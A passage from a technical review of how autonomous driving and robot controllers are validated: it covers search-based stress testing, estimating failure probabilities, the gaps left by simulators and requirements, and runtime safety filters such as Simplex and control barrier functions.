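| 2 | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Tree search and deep learning both found collisions in all three scenarios, but those found by deep learning were less unusual. Sensor noise accounts for part of the difference. In tree search, a single seed sets all the disturbances in a step, so the search can't easily remove the noise while keeping a useful movement. Without the noise, its rewards improve to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than deep learning's.

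The claim about speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues state that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed, but by their own count it needed 43% in scenario 2. They also multiplied the average number of tree search steps by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, deep learning needed about a sixth as many steps as tree search in scenario 1 and a sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2. In that scenario the pedestrian only has to keep walking for the car to hit her, so a solver that must first train a network is at a disadvantage.

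Scenario 2 is also the only one of the three from which an engineer can learn what to fix. The controller doesn't react to the pedestrian until she is in the road, and by then it has too little time. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the controller's view beyond the kerb. In scenarios 1 and 3 they blame the pedestrian, who moves toward the car, and nothing about the controller obviously needs to change. The search returned these two collisions because the requirement ruled out all collisions, not just those for which the car was responsible.

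### Evolutionary search on Baidu Apollo

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. *AV-FUZZER*, by Li, Li and colleagues, applied it to Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's driving software for public roads. The inputs are the manoeuvres of other cars, such as speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes.

AV-Fuzzer scores each run by its safety potential, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. For the example car with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, δ would be 20 − 14 = 6 m. The program measures δ four times a second and uses the lowest value as the run's score, much as robustness is calculated.

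To lower that value it uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and breeds new ones from them. Sometimes it replaces one manoeuvre with a random one (mutation), and sometimes it swaps a car in one scenario with a car from another (crossover). Scenarios with a low δ are more likely to survive into the next generation. Li and colleagues added two features:

- When a scenario comes close to a crash, a "local fuzzer" pauses the main search and tries many small variations of that scenario.
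- When the scores stop improving, the program generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those that differ most from everything it has tried.

They also excluded crashes that weren't Apollo's fault by counting only those in which it failed to keep a safe distance or give way to a vehicle with priority.

AV-Fuzzer, adaptive stress testing and random fuzzing each ran for 10 hours on a simulated freeway and another 10 hours on a simulated city street.

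| Method | Freeway | City street | Total | Distinct types in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Random fuzzing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison was fair in that all methods used the same simulator and ran for the same time. But Li and colleagues report only one search per method and street, and all these methods depend on chance. If two methods found failures at the same rate, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen about once in 550 comparisons, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about once in ten. These figures assume that each find is independent, which is doubtful for the local fuzzer because it looks for crashes right next to earlier near misses.

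The 10-hour budget also favoured the genetic algorithm, because a run took 3.6 minutes on average and only about 170 runs fit. The deep learning solver of Koren and colleagues used at least 800,000 steps on a single crosswalk, or at least 8,000 runs of up to 100 steps each, in a much simpler simulation. Li and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because reinforcement learning needs so much data.

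The baseline, adaptive stress testing, may have been weaker than it could have been. The AV-Fuzzer team adapted code from the aircraft version instead of using the version for cars. They also tuned AV-Fuzzer's mutation and crossover rates to find crashes in Apollo quickly, but describe no similar tuning for the baseline.

The result is good evidence that guided search beats random fuzzing on industrial software when each run is slow, but weak evidence that genetic algorithms are better than reinforcement learning in general. The difference in time to the first crash was smaller, at 177 minutes versus 296 on the freeway and 162 versus 224 in the city.

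The failures themselves are probably the more useful result. In one, Apollo treats two cars driving side by side as a single car in the next lane and keeps accelerating toward the one in its own lane. In another, the car ahead hits a stationary vehicle and stops abruptly. Apollo starts braking 7.3 m away at 41 km/h, but needs at least 8.75 m to stop. In a third, a car overtakes and cuts in, and Apollo doesn't slow down in time. Li and colleagues point to a similar real accident that Pony.ai reported to the California authorities.

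### Learned drivers and robot arms

Apollo combines separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Many newer controllers use a single neural network for most of this, and search works on them too. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tests two such controllers, Interfuser and Transfuser, in simulation. Its tool, Foresee, ranks moments in a drive by risk and concentrates the search on the riskiest. It found failures at a rate 187% higher than random search on Interfuser, but only 37% higher on Transfuser. A search method's advantage on one controller is therefore a poor predictor of its advantage on another.

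Other work changes how the disturbances are produced. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* trains a generative model to propose failures for a given traffic situation, so that an engineer doesn't need a new search for each one. Researchers have also begun to look for failures in learned world models, as in *Where World Models Break* (2026). These models are neural networks that predict what happens next and can serve as simulators. *RedVLA* (2026) red-teams vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Red-teaming, a term from computer security, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

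Offline search matters little if the failures it finds exist only in the simulator, and few studies check them on real machines. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one that did. It looked for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail to grasp it, plug it in or pull it open.

A vision-language model or a person chooses a few points on the object's surface. The program moves these points, and the surface between them follows smoothly. It creates a population of deformed objects this way, runs the robot's controller on each one many times in simulation, and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates. It then moves some of the points on those shapes again and repeats the process.

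On 22 household objects, the shapes the search found cut the rate of successful grasps by 76% on average. Moving the same points at random cut it by 65%, so most of the drop came from changing the shape at all. This suggests that the grasping controller was fragile to nearly any deformation.

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real robot arms, with 40 attempts for each of the two plugs and 20 for each of the other two objects.

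| Object | Original shape | Deformed shape | Deformed shape after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not reported |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not reported |

All four failures also occurred on hardware. For the two plugs, the simulator had predicted success rates of 25% and 45%, close to the real rates. This evidence is unusually direct, but it covers only four shapes and a robot that works slowly on a bench. Goel and colleagues caution against assuming such agreement for other tasks.

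There is less evidence for fast driving. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and drives off forwards. The controller's developers had reported a 90.11% success rate. In 1,152 simulated trials under other conditions, it turned the car 180° (within 10°) and left it stable in only 16.9%.

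Much of that drop comes from the controller's settings and the timing of the manoeuvre rather than from disturbances. The trials also varied the speed and the angle at which the controller moves to the next phase of the turn, and half of the 12 combinations of these settings never worked. In a quarter of the trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road. All of these failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. With the best combination of settings, and without those early starts, the success rate was 75%.

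The choice of score also mattered. A looser score, which counted the car's heading after the manoeuvre had ended, gave one combination of settings the best result, 54.2%. That combination never passed the stricter test, because the car stopped turning too early and only drifted round afterwards. A search that minimized the looser score would have moved away from these failures.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues drove a real car through only two J-turns, both at low speed and under conditions that the simulation had predicted to be safe, and both succeeded. They reproduced none of the 957 simulated failures on the real car, which is understandable because testing one could have rolled it over. The simulator also gave sideways accelerations 3.5 to 11 times as high as those in the real runs, but only about a tenth of the body roll, so its predictions about rollovers deserve little trust.

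### What the search needs to know about the controller

A black-box search needs only a copy of the controller that runs in the simulator, a way to set the disturbances, and a requirement to score each run against. But running that copy thousands of times can take a lot of computation. In the simulated car that Shi and colleagues tested, the neural network controller took up 79% of the computing time.

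Synthify avoids this by replacing the network during the search with a simple formula that imitates it. For the car, the formula calculates the steering command as a weighted sum of the heading and the distance from the centre line, plus a constant. When the search finds a failure with the formula, Synthify repeats the run with the real controller. If the real controller doesn't fail, Synthify adjusts the formula and continues searching. Over eight control systems, it found a failure 12.8 times as fast as the established tool on average. However, it can miss a failure that only the real controller would have, because the search may never try the disturbances that cause it.

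Engineers who can read the controller's code can narrow the search further. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, Sayom and Garcia (2025) studied a drone that should open its parachute whenever its battery runs low in flight. A bug in the code kept the parachute from opening when the drone was outside a certain altitude range.

One test used a simplified model of a drone that kept only the software affecting the parachute and two physical quantities, battery level and altitude. A search of this model found a mistake with a fraction of the computation needed to search the full drone. The mistake was already known, so the test shows that the simplification preserved it, not that the method can find unknown mistakes. The method also relies on code with separable parts. In a large neural network, it is hard to isolate the part that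 handles pedestrians and remove the rest.

### From a failure to a repair

After replaying a failure and ruling out a simulator error, an engineer has to find out whether a better controller could have avoided the collision. If no controller could have, the engineer needs to change the requirement or the range of disturbances, as in the crosswalk tests where a pedestrian walked into the car.

A person usually has to work out the cause of a failure. Li and colleagues found that Apollo often hit slow cars that drifted into its lane, and traced this to two faults. In some runs, Apollo's prediction module gave the other car's speed as 0 when it was moving at 4.56 m/s. In others, the prediction was correct, but the planning module had Apollo overtake across the other car's path. The collisions looked alike, but preventing them would have required fixing both modules.

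The usual way to repair a learned controller is to train it further on the failure. Goel and colleagues retrained the plug controller on the deformed plugs, and its success rate recovered, as shown in the last column of their results. They tested each repair on the same shape they had trained on, so the gain is weak evidence that retraining helps with other deformations. Retraining can also worsen performance on cases the controller already handled. In simulation, success with the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5% after training on the first deformation, although it stayed at 96% after training on the second.

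Engineers keep old failures as tests. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer describe it as common practice to maintain a set of difficult scenarios that every new version of the driving software must pass. These tests catch known failures that return, but a new version can fail in ways that none of the old scenarios contain, so engineers have to run the search again. Li and colleagues note that Baidu updates Apollo every week, so their 20-hour search fits between versions but a 200-hour search on a single computer does not.

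## How much an offline search leaves unfound

When a search stops finding failures, engineers would like to conclude that few remain. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The search reached every region of disturbances in which the controller fails.
- The simulator contains whatever will cause failures on the street.
- The requirement counts every kind of harm that engineers want to prevent.

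A longer search helps only with the first premise. In the earlier invented example, a search ten times as long would still have missed the crashes behind parked vans, because its scenarios contained no vans.

### The same failure 25 times

A search can return many failures that all lie in one region of the space it searches. Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a search program for finding collisions that need little unusual behaviour, is prone to this. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk, one behind the other, while two pedestrians crossed from opposite sides. A run counted as a failure if the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the rear car came within half a metre of the front one. The search had to return 25 failures.

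In all 25 failures found with the usual reward, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car, which could do nothing to prevent this. An engineer reading this list might conclude that the controller had no faults.

The usual reward gives every collision the same score, apart from the penalty for unusual disturbances. A slight variation on a known collision therefore scores about as well as the original, and the search gains nothing by looking for a different kind. Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed score for a collision with one that grows with its difference from earlier finds:

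score = γ × average of D(new failure, earlier failure)

The parameter γ sets the weight given to variety. To calculate D, the program divides both paths into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. If two paths run 2 m apart throughout, D is 2 m.

| Kind of failure | Usual reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the front car | 25 | 15 |
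| Front car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of iterations, the search now found two kinds of failure that may point to flaws in the controller. Still, the car couldn't have prevented 15 of the 25 failures.

A second change to the reward counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set fraction of the run. These driving rules define a safe distance and the proper response once a car is closer than that. With the values that Corso and colleagues chose, a car at 14 m/s with a stationary pedestrian ahead has to start braking 14.3 m away, almost exactly the braking distance in the running example.

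The test used one pedestrian and drew 1,000 runs from a search program trained on each reward. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the usual reward. In every collision found with the new reward, it broke the rules at some point, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

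With this correction, the search would exclude some van crashes in the invented example that a slower car would have avoided. The rules apply to how a car responds once a situation is dangerous, so a car that passes a parked van too fast still follows them if it brakes fully as soon as danger arises.

Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately in one crosswalk scenario. Their results show that the reward affects which failures a search returns. Nobody knows how many kinds of failure the scenario contains, so the results can't show what share of them the search found.

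### Evolutionary search against random testing

Sorokin and colleagues could measure that share more directly because their parking system was simple enough for them to build the reference set of failures described earlier. They simulated all 15,625 combinations of 25 values for each of the three settings, which took about 43 hours.

The researchers compared random testing with three guided methods. The first, NSGA-II, is a genetic algorithm that optimises several scores at once. The second is a version of NSGA-II that adds a score for novelty and replaces some of the weakest candidates with random ones in each generation. The third, OMOPSO, moves a swarm of candidates through the settings. All three favoured runs in which the car came close to a pedestrian while still moving fast. Each method had 2,000 simulated runs, and the researchers repeated every search ten times.

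The table gives the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest one found, so smaller values are better. The three definitions of failure differ in how close and how fast the car has to be.

| Definition of failure | Share of the grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with novelty | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
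| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the best average in every row. Under the loose definition, its advantage over all three guided methods was statistically significant. Under the medium definition, it was significant against NSGA-II and OMOPSO but not against the version with novelty. Under the strict definition, only its advantage over OMOPSO was significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, random testing did significantly better in every comparison.

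Ranking the methods by the number of failures found would have reversed the order, putting NSGA-II ahead of random testing. In one run under the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures to random testing's 89, but NSGA-II's were close together and covered less of the failing region.

Sorokin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A search on two scores looks for the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beats on both scores. These runs form at most a curve, while the failing runs fill an area. Once the search has found the closest and fastest collisions, the scores don't guide it toward the slower ones that also break the requirement.

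Pareto search can still do well at finding trade-offs. *TESTNAV* (2026) used it to look for small input changes that cause a large drop in performance. In one test, Pareto search scored 0.704 for how quickly it recovered the best trade-offs, compared with 0.510 for random search. This is consistent with the parking result, because recovering the best trade-offs is a different task from covering the failures.

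Guided search is still useful despite the parking result, because random testing works only when failures are common enough to hit. At a failure rate of 0.4%, 2,000 random runs contain about eight failures, and random testing's advantage had already shrunk. At a rate of one in a million, 2,000 random runs would find nothing 99.8% of the time. NSGA-II, a guided search method, also found its first failure sooner on average than random testing did. For a controller that rarely fails, guided search may be the only way to find failures within the testing budget, but the number it finds is a poor indicator of how many failure regions it has missed.

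### Estimating the failure probability with importance sampling

Engineers can also ask how much failure probability there is in total, instead of how many kinds of failure a search has found. When failures are rare, importance sampling can answer this with far fewer runs than plain random sampling, by steering the simulation toward dangerous disturbances and correcting for the steering. If p(**x**) is the probability of a disturbance sequence in traffic and q(**x**) its probability in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

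P̂ = (1/N) × sum of w(**x**ᵢ) over the failing runs, with w(**x**) = p(**x**) / q(**x**)

Suppose camera noise hides a pedestrian for more than half a second in 1 of 10,000 runs under traffic conditions. The simulator makes this happen in half of its runs and leaves everything else unchanged. Each run with such noise has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 200 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a crash, all of them with such noise, the estimated crash rate under traffic conditions is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000 runs.

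The random error of this estimate is about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs for the same precision.

However, the saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the controller also crashes in another 1 of 25,000 runs because a car cuts in, without any camera noise. The true failure probability is then 1 in 12,500. Only 500 of the simulated runs lack long noise, so there is a 98% chance that none of them contains this crash. In that case, the estimate stays at half the true value, and the results give no sign of the error.

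In the other 2% of cases, a cut-in crash appears with a weight of about 2 and the estimate jumps to 1 in 490 or higher. The low and high estimates cancel out over many repetitions, so importance sampling is still unbiased as long as the simulation can produce every disturbance sequence that could cause a failure in traffic. But an engineer who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

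In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested estimators on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, and does so in about 1 in 51,000 runs. The cross-entropy method, an established estimator, learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates of the failure probability averaged 54% too low. They also varied little between trials, so repeating the estimate to check it would have given an engineer false confidence.

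When runs are long, a few of them can determine the whole estimate, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each time step. If the weight is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the product is about 0.00003, and if it is 1.1, the product is about 14,000.

Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by training a neural network to pick each disturbance based on the current state. Their estimates of the failure probability averaged 4% too low for the pendulum, 2% too low for a 100-step crosswalk simulation, and 6% too high for a 200-step model of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance. The true probabilities ranged from about 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 15,000. These results are good, but the researchers could check them only because each simulation took little enough computation to run 10 million times.

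### Adaptive splitting

Adaptive splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. It starts with ordinary random runs and ranks them by a score such as the smallest gap to a pedestrian. It then discards the safest runs, replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones, and repeats this until the remaining runs reach the failure threshold. The failure probability is the product of the steps' probabilities.

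For example, suppose 1 in 10 runs has a gap below 5 m, 1 in 10 of those has a gap below 2 m, 1 in 10 of those has a gap below 0.5 m, and 1 in 10 of those ends in a collision. The failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 independent runs for each of the four steps, the random error is about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs instead of 4,000 for the same precision. The actual saving is smaller, because altered copies aren't independent and making them takes extra runs.

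In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that had driven more than 10 million miles. They simulated ten-second runs of highway driving with five other vehicles and varying weather. A run counted as a failure if OpenPilot's car and another vehicle came within 0.1 seconds of colliding at their current speeds. This happened in about 1 in 10,000 runs, or once every 1,250 simulated miles.

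Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures they had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, so the same precision took about a hundredth of the simulations.

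The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. At 1 failure in 10,000, these contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a random error of about 25%. The large saving is almost certainly real, but 16 failures are too few to check reliably whether the methods missed a less common kind of failure.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use adaptive splitting, which suits failures that build up over time. When a run becomes more dangerous than the current threshold, their program copies the run up to that moment and simulates the rest again with new sensor noise. For a highway lane change, they report better estimates from fewer simulations than with plain or importance sampling.

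They also point out that splitting converges on the true value as the number of runs grows, which importance sampling with a learned distribution doesn't guarantee. But with a limited number of runs, splitting can miss a region. Norden and colleagues note that the kinds of failure it finds depend on the number of runs and on how easily altered copies can move between regions. If sun glare and heavy rain both cause crashes, but every scenario between them is safe, copies of a glare crash may never become rain crashes.

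### Bayesian safety validation

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, but some tests give only a pass or a fail, such as whether an aircraft's camera system detected a runway. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the pass/fail results so far. The model estimates the chance of failure for untested settings and how uncertain each estimate is.

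In each round, the program picks three new tests. One explores settings where the model is most uncertain, one refines the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one samples from the predicted failing region. For all three, it favours settings that are likely in operation, although this preference fades over time for the first two. At the end, the program adds up the predicted failures, weighting each setting by its likelihood.

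The researchers tested a neural network that detects runways, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They found 571 failures in 999 simulated runs and estimated a failure probability of 0.58% per image. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 runs, giving an estimate with a random error of about 40%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 17,000 runs.

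Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, so a stable estimate could still be inaccurate. But in three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% after 999 runs.

A further test on one of these problems shows how much exploration matters. The problem had two separate failing regions, and the program had only 90 runs to estimate how many failures there were. When it used all three kinds of test, its average error was 3.6%. When it only refined the boundaries it had found, the error was 94%. When it only sampled predicted failures, the error was 22%, even though 71% of its runs failed, the highest rate of any version.

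The method has so far shown these savings with only two settings. It assumes similar values of these settings give similar results, so it treats a small failing region between tested points as safe. Moss and colleagues make their final estimate on a grid of 500 × 500 points. With ten settings, a grid with 500 values per setting would need about 10²⁷ points, so they recommend other ways of sampling for larger problems.

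### Two kinds of zero

A test that finds no failures can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the engineers chose the runs.

If they drew n independent runs from real operating conditions, and the controller fails with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

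p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system has no failures in 1,000 runs, its failure probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, engineers would need about 300 million miles without a death. Norden and colleagues quote a published estimate that such testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions.

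The bound holds only for the controller and the conditions that the engineers tested. A thousand runs on the same sunny afternoon aren't independent samples of a year's driving, and a new version of the controller needs its own test runs.

A directed search that finds no failures does not give such a bound. Suppose that a controller fails in 1% of real driving situations, all of them in heavy rain. A search starts in dry weather, finds that the gap to the pedestrian shrinks as her walking speed rises, and uses 10,000 runs to test ever faster pedestrians without trying rain. Ten thousand runs drawn from real conditions would have contained about 100 failures. The directed search finds none, and applying the rule of three to it would give an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the true rate.

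Guided searches found failures in the commercial driving system mentioned earlier after random runs had found none, so the two results are compatible. Engineers can get both kinds of evidence by dividing their runs between the two methods. If they use 3,000 of 10,000 runs for random sampling and see no failures in those, they have an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, regardless of the results of the 7,000 guided runs.

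A directed search that finds nothing is more informative if engineers know how often it misses faults. They can estimate this by planting known faults in the controller. Suppose they initially put the chance that a serious fault remains at 50%. If the search finds 8 of 10 planted faults and then nothing in the real controller, that chance falls to 17%. If it finds only 2 of 10, the chance falls to 44%. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic because engineers plant faults they have already thought of.

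### What the simulator leaves out

No search algorithm can make up for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behaviour, as Norden and colleagues point out.

The researchers' own test of OpenPilot shows how a simulator can produce crashes that wouldn't happen on the road and miss ones that would. Most cars with OpenPilot have radar, but the simulator didn't model it, so a real car might avoid some of the simulated crashes. OpenPilot's components also normally exchange messages without waiting for each other, and the order can vary from run to run. The researchers made the components run in a fixed order so that results were repeatable. As a result, the simulation can't produce a crash caused by a late or out-of-order message, and finding none there is no evidence that such crashes don't happen on the road.

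Fixing the order makes failures easier to investigate because they recur when the test is repeated. But if the real system varies, the test should vary too. If a scenario ends in a crash 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, and engineers need nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it.

The assumed operating conditions can matter as much as the simulator. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles average 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, which means 0.13% of approaches are steeper than 4.5°. If the standard deviation were 1°, 6.7% of approaches would be that steep, about 50 times as many. A detector that failed only on these steep approaches would therefore seem about 50 times safer under the first assumption. The researchers stress that their estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution and suggest learning it from flight data.

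Comparing simulation with reality means checking for two errors. The simulator may produce failures that don't happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. It may also be unable to produce some real failures, which leaves people in danger. Only the second error undermines the conclusion that few failures remain.

Physical tests of simulated failures measure only the first error. In the experiment with 3D-printed objects described earlier, all four failures recurred on real robot arms. Even if the researchers had picked the objects at random, four recurrences in four tests would be consistent with a recurrence rate as low as 47%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

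To measure the second error, engineers have to test situations the simulator predicts are safe. The J-turn study did this twice with a real car, and both turns succeeded, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. Moss and colleagues propose a similar check for the runway detector, in which pilots would fly a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and compare the results. This check would leave out approaches too dangerous to fly, where the simulator's accuracy would matter most.

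Learned simulators may reduce some of these gaps, but they depend on their training data. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that most simulators can't generate sensor data realistic enough for a perception network trained on real sensors, so they replace both the sensor and the network with a statistical model of their combined errors. The model learns from real recordings that a detector may work well at close range and badly when another car blocks the view. This is more realistic than adding the same noise everywhere, but a kind of error that is missing from the recordings is unlikely to occur in the simulation.

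Learned world models predict the whole scene, so this problem extends to all of it. A validity check like the one in *WM-Cov* removes collisions that couldn't happen on a street, but it can't add collisions that the world model never generates. A high share of valid failures among those found therefore isn't evidence that the search missed few real ones.

Repeating a search in a second simulator is cheaper than repeating it on a road, and a failure that occurs in both simulators is less likely to be caused by an error in one of them. But if both simulators leave out the same thing, their agreement doesn't show whether that omission affected the result.

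### What the requirement leaves out

The number of remaining failures also depends on how failure is defined. The parking system of Sorokin and colleagues failed in 558 of the 15,625 simulated combinations under the loose definition and in 62 under the strict one. Both counts came from the same controller and runs, so the ninefold difference was due entirely to the thresholds for distance and speed.

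A stricter threshold for failure can make a controller look safer without preventing any harm. With a looser one, engineers have to sort through events that injured nobody. The 0.1 s threshold in the OpenPilot study, for example, counts some near misses along with the crashes. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that any single score introduces a bias and suggest using several.

More runs can't reveal harm that the requirement doesn't cover. The runway detector's tests counted only missed runways as failures, so a network that reported a runway in every image would pass them all, even if it marked a motorway as the runway.

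## How a runtime filter decides on an action

A runtime filter may prevent failures that an offline search didn't find. For each action the controller proposes, the filter checks whether the vehicle could still avoid a failure after taking that action. Most filters use a safe set for this check.

### A set of states the car can stay in

In the braking example, the state consists of the car's speed v and the gap d between the car and the pedestrian. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no requirement, which here means that the car hasn't hit the pedestrian. The safe set is smaller because it contains only the states from which the car can keep meeting the requirement.

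From every state in a safe set, at least one available action must lead to a state in the set. Engineers call such a set control invariant. A car that starts inside the set can stay there indefinitely because it has such an action at every step.

For a car that can brake at rate b, the safe set contains all states with h ≥ 0, where

h = d − v²/(2b)

The value h is the gap that would remain between the car and the pedestrian if the car braked fully from now on. At 14 m/s, with a full-braking deceleration b of 7 m/s², h is 6 m when the pedestrian is 20 m ahead and 0 when she is 14 m ahead. When she is 10 m ahead, h is −4 m, so braking can no longer prevent a collision.

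The set is control invariant because full braking keeps the car inside it. While the car brakes fully, its braking distance shrinks as fast as the gap, so h stays the same. After 1 s of full braking from a gap of 20 m, the gap is 9.5 m and the speed is 7 m/s. The car then needs 3.5 m to stop, so h is still 6 m.

A filter that runs ten times a second can calculate what h would be 0.1 s later under the proposed action, and pass the action if h wouldn't be negative. The table gives this predicted h in metres for a car at 14 m/s.

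| Gap now | Speed up at 2 m/s² | Hold speed | Brake at 3 m/s² | Brake at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 16 m | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 15 m | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 14 m | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

At 16 m the filter passes all four proposed actions, including speeding up. At 15 m it passes only the two braking commands, and at 14 m it passes only full braking.

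Engineers rarely find such a simple formula for complicated machines. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for calculating a safe set in advance scale badly and may return a set much smaller than the largest possible one. A filter can instead simulate a fixed fallback from a given state. It accepts the state if the simulated fallback meets the requirement throughout and ends in a backup set, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For a car, the backup set might be standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup set might be a circle it can keep flying safely. The further ahead the filter has to simulate, the more noise and model errors can distort the result.

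### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture pairs the controller with a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. On every pass through the loop, the filter takes these steps:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. It checks whether the backup controller could keep the vehicle safe from there.
3. If so, it passes the proposal. If not, it switches to the backup controller.
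4. It returns control to the main controller once a release condition holds.

With full braking as the backup, the filter lets the car hold 14 m/s when the gap is 16 m but brakes fully when it is 15 m. If the filter returned control as soon as the proposed actions became acceptable again, the car might alternate between braking hard and speeding up. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup controller active until, for example, the car has stopped.

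Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the F-16 with the unconscious student pilot, is a filter of this kind. It simulates one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g. When the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

The designers of this aircraft collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", so the system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling. To find out when pilots would accept an intervention, researchers had them fly toward the ground and start the recovery at the limit of their comfort. These flights led to the criterion that an activation isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Avoiding nuisance activations mattered because pilots could switch the system off and lose its protection.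 One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so.

A Simplex filter guarantees that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever the controller proposes. This guarantee holds only if the backup controller keeps the vehicle safe from every state the filter accepts and the prediction in the first step is correct.

### The control barrier function filter

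A Simplex filter does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. A control barrier function filter starts earlier and corrects more gently, by limiting how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α. If α is 2 per second, h may shrink at up to 12 m/s when h is 6 m, at up to 2 m/s when h is 1 m, and not at all when h is 0. The car can therefore approach the edge of the safe set but can't cross it.

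For a car with acceleration a and a stationary pedestrian, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the inequality gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 14 m/s, with b = 7 m/s² and α = 2, the upper limit on acceleration in m/s² is h − 7. With the pedestrian 20 m ahead, h is 6, so the limit is −1 and the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the controller commands a constant speed, the filter changes the command to braking at 1 m/s², the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. If the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

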